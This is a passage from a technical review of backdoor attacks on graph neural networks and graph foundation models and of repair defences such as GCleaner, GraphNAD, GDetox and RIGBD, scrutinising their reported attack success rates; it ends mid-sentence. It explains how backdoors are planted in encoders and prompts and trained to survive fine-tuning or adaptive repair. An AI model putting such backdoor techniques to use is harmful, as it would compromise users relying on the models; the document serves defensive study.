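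GFM-BA does not change the encoder. The attacker takes a model trained without tampering and searches for triggers that push a node's representation to a chosen place, which Luo and colleagues describe as using backdoor logic already latent in the model. These triggers are closer to adversarial examples than to a planted backdoor, so fine-tuning has no planted association between trigger and class to erase. Fine-tuning on clean examples keeps each class's representations roughly where they were, so a trigger that moves nodes into one class's region should still work. GFM-BA's persistence is a real problem for users, but it is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning removes backdoors that came from tampered training. CrossBA and GCBA provide better evidence because they change the encoder.

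The fine-tuning test used only a loose measure of success, which required the triggered nodes to go to one fixed class, whichever class that was. When Luo and colleagues required a class chosen in advance, CrossBA's ASR on Cora with a frozen encoder was about 14%. That is the one in seven expected when the attacker cannot choose among the seven classes. GFM-BA's attacker can choose the class by trying several triggers on the live system and keeping one that gives the desired label. Its ASR by the stricter measure was between 78.5% and 100%.

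### Backdoors planted in a prompt

A user may also get a clean encoder from a reputable publisher and a backdoored prompt from an unknown source. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with GraphCLIP, a foundation model for graphs whose nodes carry text. GraphCLIP classifies each node by comparing its representation with those of written class descriptions and picking the closest. The attacker can tamper only with the prompt, a vector added to the features of every node.

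Older attacks optimise the features of their trigger nodes, but here a language model computes those features from text, so the attacker cannot set them directly. Xue and colleagues therefore ran GTA and UGBA without that optimisation. Their own attack, DTGBA, uses a language model to lightly reword the target node's text and links the node to existing texts that suit the trigger. A variant, DTGBA++, adds random noise to the prompt during the attacker's training so that the backdoor also works for prompts near the original one.

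The attackers trained their prompts on five examples per class. The user then tuned the prompt on ten new clean examples per class (70 papers on Cora and 60 on Citeseer). The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

| Attack | Cora: ASR | Cora: clean accuracy | Citeseer: ASR | Citeseer: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 67.68% → 17.02% | 58.06% → 73.34% | 65.36% → 4.62% | 56.32% → 73.08% |
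| UGBA | 68.89% → 16.15% | 57.50% → 73.10% | 66.88% → 4.63% | 54.90% → 73.25% |
| DTGBA | 92.88% → 55.72% | 67.99% → 73.68% | 95.30% → 49.85% | 71.56% → 73.20% |
| DTGBA++, most noise | 98.63% → 72.81% | 69.75% → 74.04% | 99.68% → 89.45% | 71.86% → 74.09% |

Tuning almost eliminated the two older backdoors. Cora has seven classes and Citeseer has six, so ordinary mistakes would produce ASRs about as high as those that remained. This is the clearest success for a small clean set on graphs, but these backdoors were easy to remove. A prompt without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of about 71% on both datasets, and the backdoored prompts scored 13 to 17 points lower. They misclassified more than 40% of clean nodes, so a user who checked their accuracy would probably have rejected them. Those errors also produced larger gradients during clean training than a well-hidden backdoor would have.

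A poor fit cannot be the only reason tuning weakened the backdoor, because DTGBA's prompt on Citeseer was as accurate as a clean one and its ASR still fell by 45 points. Adding noise during the attacker's training helped the backdoor survive tuning only when there was enough of it. On Citeseer, DTGBA++ trained with the smallest amount of noise had an ASR of 50% after tuning, no better than DTGBA, while training with ten times as much noise left it with 89%.

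Some of the attack's remaining success after tuning may not come from a backdoor. To test the effect of rewording alone, Xue and colleagues gave the reworded texts to a classifier trained only on clean text. With the rewording instructions that worked best on Cora, the classifier put 39% of the texts in the target class, which could account for much of the 56% success rate that remained after tuning. On Citeseer it put only about 9% there, so the wording explains little of the remaining 50%. The added links may also make a clean model more likely to put a node in the target class, and no test with a clean prompt rules this out.

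### Training a prompt to withstand fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues had earlier built resistance into a prompt more systematically. Their attack, TGPA, also leaves an honest encoder frozen, and the attacker supplies both the prompt and the task head. Fine-tuning changes the prompt from p to p + δ for some unknown δ. The attacker therefore trains for the worst change within a certain size:

minimise over p: L_clean(p) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_backdoor(p + δ)

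The first term keeps clean accuracy high. The second keeps the backdoor's loss low everywhere within a distance ε of the prompt, as measured on the attacker's own examples. FT-SAM, the defence for image models, uses a similar inner maximisation. The second term covers only changes to the prompt, so it doesn't directly protect the backdoor against changes to the head.

GraphPrompt's head has no weights, only a centre for each class, which it computes from the representations of the class's labelled examples. It gives a new node the label of the most similar centre. To "fine-tune" this head, Lin and colleagues added clean nodes and recomputed the centres, without any gradient steps. They had 100 labelled examples per class, or 700 nodes on Cora, which is far more than most few-shot users would have.

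The experiments on Cora varied what the user changed. The "resistance term" is the second term with its worst-case δ. Without it, the attack still trains a backdoor, but only for the original prompt.

| What the user changes | ASR without resistance term | ASR with resistance term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| The prompt | 85.4% | 89.7% |
| The class centres | 41.0% | 76.3% |
| Both | 39.1% | 80.1% |

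Updating the centres halved the attack success rate when the attacker had not prepared for it. The results on the other two networks were similar. Without the resistance term, 45.2% of triggered nodes on Citeseer and 37.6% on Pubmed still received the target label. With the term, these figures rose to 78.1% and 74.6%.

In Lin and colleagues' results with resistance training, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 91.3% to 76.3% on Cora, from 94.2% to 78.1% on Citeseer and from 88.3% to 74.6% on Pubmed. These drops of about 14 to 16 points are inconsistent with their statement that the ASR fell by less than 5%. Resistance training still clearly helped the attacker.

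The update also lowered the clean accuracy of an unattacked model on Cora from 73.7% to 67.6%, so a user checking accuracy would have had little reason to keep the update. In another test, the user kept the attacker's prompt but replaced the attacker's head with a new one trained on clean data. The ASR was 81.0% to 87.5% on the three networks. Replacing the head was therefore no better than updating it, and the backdoor does not depend on the attacker's class centres.

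Tuning the prompt alone lowered the ASR by only 3.2 points, even without the resistance term, whereas in Xue and colleagues' experiments it lowered GTA's ASR by 51 points on Cora. The two prompt studies therefore disagree with each other, so the disagreement isn't simply between encoders and prompts.

### Why the results conflict

The encoder and prompt studies take their first measurements at different stages. Luo and colleagues took theirs after the user had adapted the model with clean examples, because a downstream classifier can't be built without that step. Their second measurement shows only the additional effect of unfreezing the encoder. In the prompt studies, the first measurement is of the attacker's finished prompt, before it is trained on any of the user's data. Backdoors that clean training removes easily would therefore already be gone by the encoder study's first measurement,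 but would appear as large drops in the prompt studies. GCBA may be an example, since its ASR with SAMGPT was between 52% and 68% before the encoder was unfrozen.

The share of parameters that the user retrains probably matters too, and tuning a prompt of 128 numbers may affect a backdoor more than retraining an encoder of 200,000 weights. A trigger can rely on encoder weights that clean data hardly use, and five examples per class barely change most weights. In a prompt, each entry affects every node, clean or triggered, so the products in the sum above are less likely to be zero. This would explain Xue and colleagues' result but not TGPA's prompt, which lost almost nothing when the user tuned it. Nonzero products can also have either sign, so some changes that help on clean nodes will strengthen the trigger.

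The learning rates also differed. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder at 0.001. Xue and colleagues trained their prompts at 0.01 and give no separate rate for the user's tuning, so that may also have used 0.01, ten times Luo's rate. In image models, higher rates removed backdoors that lower rates left intact, but neither graph study varied the rate.

The number of clean examples is a less likely explanation for whether a backdoor survives. Going from five examples per class to ten might help a little, but training on thousands of molecules did not remove GTA's backdoor from an encoder, and 100 examples per class barely weakened TGPA when the user tuned only the prompt. More examples help only if training on them updates the parameters that the backdoor uses.

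The design of the attacks probably explains much of the difference in results. GTA and UGBA had to attack GraphCLIP without their usual control over features, and the resulting prompts fitted clean data badly. TGPA started from an accurate clean prompt and optimised the trigger features. Even without the resistance term, its clean accuracy on Cora was within a point of an unattacked model's. CrossBA shaped the encoder itself, and it may also have benefited from a looser measure of success, which accepts any single class. If fine-tuning moved all the triggered nodes to a different class, the attack could still count as a success by that measure, but it would count as a failure in the prompt studies, which fix the target class beforehand.

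Several comparisons could separate these explanations:

- **Location of the backdoor.** Plant the same trigger once in an encoder and once in a prompt, with equal ASR and clean accuracy at the start. Then let the user train the prompt, the head, the encoder or all three, using the same examples each time.
- **Learning rate.** Repeat the CrossBA test at 0.01 and 0.1, and report how far the weights move and what happens to clean accuracy.
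- **Number of examples.** Go from 5 to 100 per class while holding the number of training steps fixed.
- **Attack design.** Compare a poorly fitted prompt with one that matches an honest prompt's clean accuracy, since only the second would be likely to deceive a careful user.

Each comparison also needs a control that tests the same triggers on a clean encoder with a clean prompt, and the target class should stay the same throughout.

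A user who distrusts a prompt need not wait for these experiments, because a prompt is easy to replace. In Xue and colleagues' tests on Cora, a prompt trained without a backdoor on ten examples per class had a clean accuracy of 70.8%. Tuning an attacker's prompt on ten examples gave 73% to 74%, perhaps because the attacker's training examples had helped. Keeping the suspect prompt would therefore gain about three points of accuracy but risk keeping a backdoor that still worked 73% of the time. An encoder is much harder to replace, so its users would need a repair that changes the weights ordinary fine-tuning barely moves.

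## Repair experiments: distillation and unlearning with a small clean set

Two repair methods have removed far more of the backdoor from graph classifiers than plain fine-tuning did. With a 3% clean set, GCleaner (2024) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 7%, and GraphNAD (2025) lowered it to below 5%. The teams behind them overlap and share a first author, Jiale Zhang of Yangzhou University. GCleaner searches the model for a pattern that works like the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, which explains why the backdoor weakens. GraphNAD's success is much harder to explain because it uses only clean graphs and the guidance of a second model that may have the same backdoor.

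Both methods use distillation. The defender has no clean model to use as the teacher, so they fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set, freeze it, and use that copy instead. The original model is the student and becomes the repaired model.

### GCleaner: finding a substitute trigger

GCleaner relies on a difference in how clean and backdoored models represent graphs. In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's representations of different graphs. Adding a trigger to the graphs raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42 in a clean model, but from 0.42–0.50 to 0.79–0.91 in models backdoored by four different attacks. The trigger dominates the representation, so a backdoored model represents graphs similarly even when they have little else in common. A defender who does not know the trigger can still search for a pattern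 that raises the similarity this way.

The search needs a place to put the pattern. GCleaner runs GNNExplainer, a method that estimates how much each node contributes to a prediction, and picks the n least important nodes in each clean graph. A small neural network takes these nodes' features and produces features and links for n replacement nodes. Training adjusts this network to

minimise Σ_(p,q) max(0, τ − cos(F(G′_p), F(G′_q)))

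where G′ is a graph with the replacement nodes, F is the backdoored model, and the sum covers all pairs of graphs in a batch. A pair adds nothing to the loss once its similarity reaches the threshold τ. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would make the graphs less alike, but the text describes maximising similarity.) The important nodes stay in place and still support the true class, so a substitute trigger has to override them, as a real trigger would.

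The defender then trains the student S with the frozen teacher T to minimise

‖S(G′) − S(G)‖² + ‖S(G) − T(G)‖² + λ Σ_l ‖H_l(G′) − H_l(G)‖

S(G) and T(G) are the class scores that the student and teacher give to graph G. The trigger term, on the left, trains the student to give the same scores with and without the substitute. The teacher term keeps the student's scores on clean graphs close to the teacher's. H_l is a heat map for layer l that estimates how much each node contributes to a class score. The heat-map term makes these estimates similar with and without the substitute.

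The earlier linear example shows how this differs from fine-tuning. Its score was s = 3x + 6z, where z was the trigger feature, and the trigger weight had zero gradient on clean examples. If the substitute sets z to 1, the trigger term is the square of the trigger weight, 36, and its gradient is 12, so training reduces the weight. If the substitute exploits another weakness and leaves z at 0, the gradient is again zero. The repair therefore depends on how well the substitute activates the real backdoor.

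Zhang and colleagues tested GCleaner on GIN models with 5% of the training graphs poisoned. They used four attacks: the random-subgraph attack of 2020, GTA, one that puts the trigger on the most important nodes, and one that builds triggers from common or rare small subgraphs (motifs). The table gives the range over these attacks.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
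|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79–91% | 0–3.4% | 68–70% | 67–68% |
| COLLAB (scientific collaborations) | 77–83% | 2.0–4.9% | 79–80% | 77–79% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 96–99% | 2.0–6.8% | 95–98% | 95–96% |
| Fingerprint | 94–100% | 3.1–6.9% | 60–62% | 59–61% |

No repair lowered accuracy by more than 2.7 points. With 1% clean data, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below about 10% on all four datasets. Results with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models were similar, with an ASR below 8%.

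The Bitcoin results are weak evidence. About 72% of the Bitcoin graphs belong to the class the attacker did not target, so a model that always predicted that class would beat the repaired models on both measures, with an accuracy of about 72% and an ASR of zero. Accuracy was already low before the repair, so GCleaner did not cause the problem, but a repair can't be judged on a classifier this weak. AIDS is a better test, because the repair removed almost all of the attack's success while accuracy stayed around 95%.

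On AIDS, the trigger term alone cut the random-subgraph attack's ASR from 95.84% to 9.74%, but accuracy dropped from 97.14% to 79.12%. Adding the teacher term brought accuracy back to 92.41%, with an ASR of 13.01%. Adding the heat-map term as well lowered the ASR to 6.64% and raised accuracy to 95.37%. The substitute trigger thus accounts for most of the drop in ASR, and the teacher mainly limits the damage to normal predictions.

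### Where to put the substitute and how large to make it

To test whether the position matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with the substitute trigger in random places. These substitutes fooled the backdoored model 82% to 100% of the time, about as often as those on unimportant nodes. But after unlearning, the real triggers still had an attack success rate of 15% to 31%, compared with 2% to 7% when GNNExplainer chose the position. Two other explanation methods worked about as well as GNNExplainer.

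Zhang and colleagues think that a random position lets the search find an accidental weakness in the model rather than the backdoor, but their measurements give this little support. They compared the model's features for graphs with real triggers and graphs with substitutes, and the randomly placed substitutes were the closer match for three of the four attacks. A different explanation is that random placement sometimes overwrites the nodes that show a graph's true class. The trigger term then trains the student to keep its old answer after the evidence for it is gone, rather than to ignore a trigger.

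The defender must also guess the trigger's size. On the AIDS dataset, a one-node substitute trigger left an attack success rate of 23%, and larger substitutes removed more of the backdoor. But accuracy fell from 98% with one node to 81% with the largest substitute tested. A real defender can measure only accuracy, and choosing the size by accuracy would favour the one-node substitute, which removes the least of the backdoor.

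Other public data can partly replace the clean set. Zhang and colleagues repaired AIDS models with graphs from NCI1, another set of molecules, and from COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. In both cases the attack success rate ended up between 9% and 13%, and accuracy between 88% and 93%. The COLLAB result fits the idea that unlearning depends more on the right substitute trigger than on the right clean graphs.

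An attacker who knows about GCleaner can train the backdoored model to represent triggered graphs differently from one another, so that they form no cluster for the search to find. On the AIDS dataset, an attacker who did this strongly enough to matter could not keep both the ASR and clean accuracy high. Zhang and colleagues concede that the substitute then becomes an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and that unlearning it does not completely remove the backdoor.

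### GraphNAD: matching a fine-tuned copy

GraphNAD does without a substitute trigger. It adapts *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), a repair method for image models that compares where the teacher and the student are most active. "Attention" here means the amount of activity at each node, which any GNN has, and not the learned neighbour weights of a GAT. For node v in a given layer, Zhang and colleagues in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* define it as

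A(v) = (d_v / d_max) · Σ_c |F_c(v)|^p

where F_c(v) is the activation of channel c at the node, d_v is the node's degree, and d_max is the highest degree in the graph. The team found that p = 2 worked best.

For three nodes with degrees 4, 2 and 2 and activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the sums of squares (p = 2) are 1, 5 and 18. The degree factors are 1, ½ and ½, so the attention values are 1, 2.5 and 9. GraphNAD then divides these values by the length of the vector they form, √(1 + 6.25 + 81) ≈ 9.39, which gives 0.11, 0.27 and 0.96, so most of the attention is on the third node.

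Suppose the teacher has activations of (1, 1) at the third node and agrees with the student everywhere else. Its attention values are 1, 2.5 and 1, or 0.35, 0.87 and 0.35 after normalisation. The attention loss for this layer is the distance between the teacher's and student's normalised vectors, about 0.89. Lowering it makes the student less active at the third node relative to the others. The defender would want this if the node belonged to a trigger, but the clean set contains no triggers.

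The attention map combines all the channels at a node into one value, so it can't show which of them are active. For example, activations of (3, 3) and (0, 4.24) produce the same value. GraphNAD therefore adds a relation loss, which uses the full activations. For each pair of layers, it takes the difference between their activations, scaled to length 1, and compares the distribution of these differences in the student with that in the teacher. To do this, it projects both sets of differences onto random lines, sorts the projected values and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other. The loss is meant to provide extra information, about how the network transforms a graph from layer to layer, when there are few graphs to learn from.

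The student minimises

L = ℓ(S(G), y) + β · L_attention + γ · L_relation

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean graphs, and β and γ are both 1 by default. The student gets 30 epochs of distillation, with the same batch size and learning rate as the teacher's fine-tuning.

The main results are again for GIN models. Each cell gives the ASR before and after the repair, with clean accuracy in brackets.

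| Dataset | Random subgraph | GTA | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 96.34% → 1.47% (68.42% → 71.34%) | 95.52% → 1.49% (73.25% → 72.61%) | 42.68% → 1.47% (73.16% → 69.43%) |
| COLLAB | 77.49% → 0.74% (79.52% → 75.14%) | 92.36% → 0.49% (80.43% → 77.57%) | 81.46% → 0.49% (79.71% → 74.00%) |
| AIDS | 80.86% → 0.62% (97.86% → 97.14%) | 100% → 0.62% (99.25% → 99.29%) | 77.50% → 0.63% (98.21% → 98.93%) |
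| Fingerprint | 91.67% → 0.79% (61.62% → 59.83%) | 99.13% → 3.48% (60.26% → 58.97%) | 100% → 1.03% (61.11% → 59.40%) |

These attack success rates (ASRs) are much lower than the 42% that plain fine-tuning left in a GIN on PROTEINS with more clean data. With 1% clean data, the ASR after GraphNAD was still below 10% on all four datasets, and it stayed below 7% with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models.

The paper does not compare GraphNAD with GCleaner, but a rough comparison is possible because both papers list the same starting figures for the random-subgraph and motif attacks on COLLAB. GCleaner reduced ASR to 2.46% and 4.93%, respectively, with accuracies of 79.14% and 77.84%. GraphNAD removed slightly more of the backdoor but lost about four points more accuracy.

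An ablation, almost certainly on AIDS, separates the two distillation losses:

| Losses used besides the classification loss | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.66% | 91.18% |
| Relation loss only | 10.31% | 90.00% |
| Attention loss only | 3.61% | 89.71% |
| Both | 0.62% | 97.50% |

The attention loss accounts for most of the backdoor removal. Zhang and colleagues credit the relation loss with preserving accuracy, but accuracy was slightly lower with that loss alone than with neither loss. Accuracy improved only when both losses were used, by more than six points, and other factors may have contributed to that gain.

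### How many clean graphs "3%" means

The paper defines the clean share in two ways, so 3% of AIDS could mean 12 graphs (3% of the test split) or 60 (3% of the whole dataset). The reported accuracies fit a clean set of 60. Each accuracy has to be a whole number of correct graphs divided by the number tested, and the first three in the ablation are 310, 306 and 305 out of 340. The AIDS test split has 400 graphs, and removing 60 leaves 340.

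The ablation's last accuracy, 97.50%, corresponds to 273 out of 280 graphs and is not possible with 340. The team therefore probably measured it in a different run with other test graphs, which may explain part of the jump in accuracy. All the AIDS accuracies after repair in the main table also fit 280 graphs, and those for the other datasets fit about 70% of each test split. The other 30% would be 120 graphs on AIDS. Some of these may have served another purpose, such as choosing settings, so the defender in the main experiment had between 12 and 120 graphs, most likely at least 60.

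The same fractions suggest that the main figures come from single runs, although the paper describes its results as averages of five. The team took the clean set from the test split. Testing on those same graphs would inflate the results, but the smaller totals suggest that the team removed them first. The clean graphs still come from the same source as the test graphs, and a defender who collects their own data cannot assume it will match in this way.

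Zhang and colleagues tested this harder case by repairing models trained on the AIDS dataset with two other sets of molecules. With NCI1, the attack success rate was 18.04% for the random-subgraph attack and 0.52% for the other two attacks. With NCI109, it was between 0% and 8.24%. Accuracy was between 81% and 96%, compared with at least 97% when the repair used AIDS graphs.

Some of the lowest ASRs here may be misleading. The paper lists class 1 as the target on AIDS, but its plots of the model's features show triggers attached to graphs of class 1, which makes sense only if the target is class 0. In that case, a model that always predicted class 1 would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 80%. The repair of GTA with NCI109 had an ASR of zero and an accuracy of 81.76%, which is hardly better.

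### Why a student might lose a backdoor that its teacher keeps

GraphNAD's teacher is only a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, and the paper does not report its ASR. The ablation roughly indicates what it would be, because a student trained with neither distillation loss is also just a fine-tuned copy, and its ASR was 38.66%. If the student matched such a teacher exactly, both distillation losses would be zero and the backdoor would still work more than a third of the time. To reach an ASR of 0.62%, the student has to become less vulnerable to the backdoor than its teacher.

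A related method reports the teacher's ASR directly. Sui, Zhang and colleagues, in *GDetox*, repair encoders that learned without labels, using the same attention formula and several of the same researchers. On the citation network Cora, their teacher had an ASR of 59.74%, and the student trained from it had 0.37%. They then replaced the teacher's training with three simpler kinds:

| How the team trained the teacher | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR |
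|---|---|---|
| GDetox's own method | 59.74% | 0.37% |
| Randomly deleting edges | 65.80% | 8.32% |
| Altering the graph's spectrum | 68.15% | 14.64% |
| Randomised smoothing | 70.12% | 25.42% |

All four students were much cleaner than their teachers, so the effect is not limited to one experiment. Cleaner teachers also had cleaner students. But teachers that differed by a few points had students that differed by much more, which means the students were not simply copying their teachers' response to the trigger.

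Distillation on clean examples can filter out a backdoor when the student starts with random weights, because the student learns only what the teacher does with those examples. This is a common account of distillation, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* uses it to describe repair when no clean teacher is available. The argument does not apply to GraphNAD, whose student starts with the backdoored weights and so has the backdoor before distillation begins.

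Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that clean graphs activate the backdoor's units only weakly, so the teacher and the student barely differ on those graphs. Raising activations to a power magnifies the differences, and the attention loss can then correct the units responsible. In their attention maps of triggered graphs, the backdoored model is most active at the trigger and the repaired model is not.

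The maps confirm that the behaviour changed but don't show why. The argument about powers also has a problem, because squaring magnifies differences between large activations and shrinks small activations. A backdoor unit with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the attention value when p = 1 but only 0.01 when p = 2, and its gradient falls from 1 to 0.2. If the backdoor's units are only weakly active on clean graphs, squaring should make them harder to correct. In the team's own tests, GraphNAD worked nearly as well without magnification (p = 1), with an ASR between 0.5% and 7.4% after repair.

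*Neural Attention Distillation* suggests that the student benefits both from the fine-tuning that has already weakened the teacher's backdoor and from its own training on clean data. This fits the image experiments, in which fine-tuning both the teacher and the student gave a much lower ASR. The paper adds that a student trained for too long can overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. That would explain why the method can work for a while, but not why the student outperforms the teacher.

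The form of the attention loss may be part of the answer. GraphNAD uses the distance between the two attention maps rather than the squared distance, so the gradient does not shrink as the maps approach each other. If the maps differ by 0.01, the gradient with respect to the student's map has length 1 for the plain distance and 0.02 for the squared distance. The ordinary classification loss also has almost no gradient on graphs that the model already classifies confidently. The attention loss would therefore keep changing the student's units long after ordinary fine-tuning had stopped changing them, damaging any backdoor that shared those units. Large training steps removed backdoors from image models in much the same way.

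Nobody has tested this explanation, and it has gaps. With 60 clean graphs in one batch, 30 epochs are only 30 small steps. In the linear example, where no unit responds to both the trigger and clean graphs, the attention loss gives the trigger weight no gradient either. GraphNAD could therefore succeed only against backdoors that share units with the normal task. Replacing the distance with its square and changing nothing else would be an easy test of how much the size of the gradient matters.

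The student may not simply have lost the backdoor. On PROTEINS, the model repaired after GTA had an accuracy of 72.61% and an ASR of 1.49%. If the trigger no longer had any effect, the model would wrongly assign the target label to only about 1.5% of ordinary graphs from the other class. Nearly all its errors would then be on graphs of the target class, and it would have to misclassify about two thirds of them, but Zhang and colleagues report only some loss of accuracy on that class. Alternatively, the trigger may still have an effect but now make the model less likely to assign the target label. In either case, the repaired model would differ from one trained without the attack, and only a comparison with a clean model on the same triggered graphs could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

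### Adapting the attack to GraphNAD

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GraphNAD works. This attacker adds the attention loss to GTA's training so that the backdoored model's attention resembles a clean model's, which would leave the repair less to correct.

| Dataset | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
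| PROTEINS | 91.25% | 5.00% | 75.79% | 65.79% |
| COLLAB | 95.80% | 0.00% | 78.24% | 66.00% |
| AIDS | 97.94% | 0.52% | 99.12% | 98.24% |
| Fingerprint | 100% | 7.86% | 59.86% | 58.80% |

GraphNAD still removed the backdoor, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 12 points on COLLAB and 10 on PROTEINS, losses that the paper calls minimal. After ordinary GTA, the repair had lowered accuracy by less than three points on COLLAB and less than one on PROTEINS. If a defender rejected any repair that lowered accuracy by ten points or more, the attacker would have succeeded on two of the four datasets.

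The attack targets only the attention loss, but in the ablation the relation loss alone removed most of the backdoor. An attack that targeted both losses would be a harder test.

### The comparison with anti-backdoor learning

Both papers compare their method with three others. Two of these, edge pruning and randomised smoothing, alter the graph instead of repairing the model. The third is anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a method developed for images. Models tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so ABL sets aside the training examples whose loss falls fastest, then trains the model to do worse on them, which is a form of unlearning.

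In the GCleaner paper, ABL did much worse than GCleaner, leaving an ASR of between 11% and 55%. In the GraphNAD paper, its ASR ranged from 3% to 74%, and accuracy often dropped sharply. Against GTA on AIDS, ABL had an ASR of 55.10% and an accuracy of 95.00% in the GCleaner paper, but 9.88% and 82.50% in the GraphNAD paper. ABL can apparently remove more of the backdoor with a larger loss of accuracy, but neither paper varies ABL's settings to show how well it can balance the two.

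The GCleaner paper explains ABL's poor results by arguing that models don't learn graph triggers especially fast, but it also justifies its own trigger search by observing that models learn backdoored graphs much faster than clean ones. The two claims can't both be generally true. ABL also needs the poisoned training data, which a defender who received a finished model would not have, so it is not a real alternative in the setting that GCleaner and GraphNAD address. Stronger forms of fine-tuning would be a real alternative, but neither paper includes them.

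### Later methods and the lack of replications

No independent team appears to have published a replication of GCleaner or GraphNAD. Later work on graph defences mostly concerns other settings. Yang and colleagues, for instance, tested their 2026 defence against nine attacks, but it detects triggers at the level of single nodes, and they did not compare it with repairs for graph classifiers. The main follow-ups come from Zhang's group.

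GDetox is the most useful of these because it covers node classification, which both earlier papers left as an open problem. With 5% clean data, Sui and colleagues reduced the ASR of five attacks on four networks from between 31% and 88% to below 4%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. With 1% clean data, the ASR on Cora was still about 12%. They trained far longer than GraphNAD does, with 500 epochs for the teacher and 300 for the student, and used a learning rate five times as high. They also avoided fine-tuning the teacher on labelled data, because they expect fine-tuning to draw the trigger closer to the target class when the attack has left the labels correct. If they are right, GraphNAD's way of training its teacher could strengthen some clean-label attacks. They compared GDetox with four other defences but not with GraphNAD.

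The group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, has also adapted the method to federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the copies. *MULTIKD* uses the organisations' models as teachers for the combined model, even though some may be malicious. The paper argues that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean graphs and so can still teach the normal task. That explains why the combined model stays accurate, but not why the backdoor disappears. Some of the teachers may also be honest, so *MULTIKD* is a weaker test than GraphNAD of whether backdoored teachers can help remove a backdoor.

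In MULTIKD's ablation, the relation loss worked better than the attention loss, the opposite of GraphNAD's result. On three datasets, the attention loss alone left an ASR of 26% to 43%, while the relation loss alone left 14% to 18%. With both, the ASR was between 0.5% and 6.8%. The formulas differ somewhat between the methods, but the disagreement makes it hard to credit either loss in particular. In both studies, the combination worked much better than either loss alone.

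Attention distillation also failed to remove a backdoor from a model that answers questions about images, as described in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026). Distilling the part that processes the images lowered the ASR only from 92.00% to 89.33%, and the score on clean questions fell by about three points. The backdoor may have depended partly on the language part of the model, which the repair left unchanged. A graph classifier is much smaller, and GraphNAD aligns all its layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the method will work on larger graph models, such as the pre-trained encoders that have proved hardest to repair.

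ULRL, a repair method for image models, uses neither a teacher nor substitute triggers. In *Unified neural backdoor removal with only few clean samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2025) first train the backdoored model to do worse on the clean set, the reverse of fine-tuning. An earlier version of the work, *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), stops this phase once clean accuracy falls below a set level and uses the final classifier's weights to identify suspicious units. ULRL then gives those units new random weights and retrains them, with a penalty for returning to their old values.

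Resetting a unit removes its part of the backdoor even if clean data provide no gradient for it, but finding the right units is difficult. In the linear example, training in reverse on clean data would change only the task weight, so the method would flag the wrong weight. The method therefore depends on real backdoors disturbing units that clean data also use. Min and colleagues report large reductions in ASR for 12 kinds of backdoor with 1% clean data. That is 500 images for the CIFAR-10 training set, but 1% of PROTEINS is only 11 graphs. No one seems to have tried ULRL on a graph network.

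## Defences that work on the poisoned training graph

A victim who still has the poisoned training graph can search it for tampering and then train a new model. Unlike fine-tuning, this search needs no clean set, which is a large advantage. Several methods of this kind cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% in the papers that introduced them, but later papers report much worse results for some of them. A model with a very low ASR can still respond to the trigger in a different way.

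In most of these methods, the defender trains a model on the poisoned graph, looks for nodes or edges that behave oddly, and trains a second model either without them or to counteract their effect. The methods differ mainly in the sign of poisoning they look for. The experiments below concern node classification unless stated otherwise.

### Dissimilar neighbours and outliers

The simplest defence is Dai and colleagues' edge pruning, which deletes the edges between the least similar nodes and needs neither labels nor a model. Zhang and Dai's outlier filter also needs no labels, but it relies on an autoencoder trained on the poisoned graph.

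In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang and colleagues tested both on six networks with 40 to 565 poisoned nodes. The table gives the range of ASRs across these networks, and the last column shows their own method, RIGBD.

| Attack | No defence | Edge pruning | Outlier filter | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75–100% | 0–28% | 0–2% | 0–0.3% |
| UGBA | 93–100% | 91–99% | 0–2% | 0–0.1% |
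| DPGBA | 91–100% | 89–95% | 90–99% | 0–0.3% |

Pruning does not remove UGBA's triggers because they were built to resemble their neighbours. DPGBA's triggers were built to pass an outlier detector as well as resemble their neighbours.

Pruning is also imprecise, even when it works. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that pruning caught every GTA trigger on the citation network Cora, but more than 99% of the nodes it flagged were clean.

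Deleting clean edges can help the attacker. In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues tested pruning against EBA, an attack that changes some of a node's own features. On Cora, pruning raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 72% to 100%. Pruning had no trigger edge to delete, and the clean neighbours it removed had been diluting the altered features. Similarly, pruning raised the ASR of GCBA, a clean-label attack that also alters features, from 82% to nearly 100%.

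### Predictions that change when edges disappear

RIGBD looks for nodes whose predictions depend heavily on a few edges. It first trains a model on the poisoned graph, using a version of message passing without self-connections. It then deletes each edge with probability ½, records the new predictions, restores the graph and repeats this, 20 times in the main experiments. The score of node v is

s(v) = Σ_k KL(p_v, p_v^k)

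where p_v is the original prediction, p_v^k is the prediction in round k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose a poisoned node in a two-class network has one trigger edge and three honest neighbours. With the trigger, the model gives the target class a probability of 95%, and without it 5%. Each round that deletes the trigger edge adds

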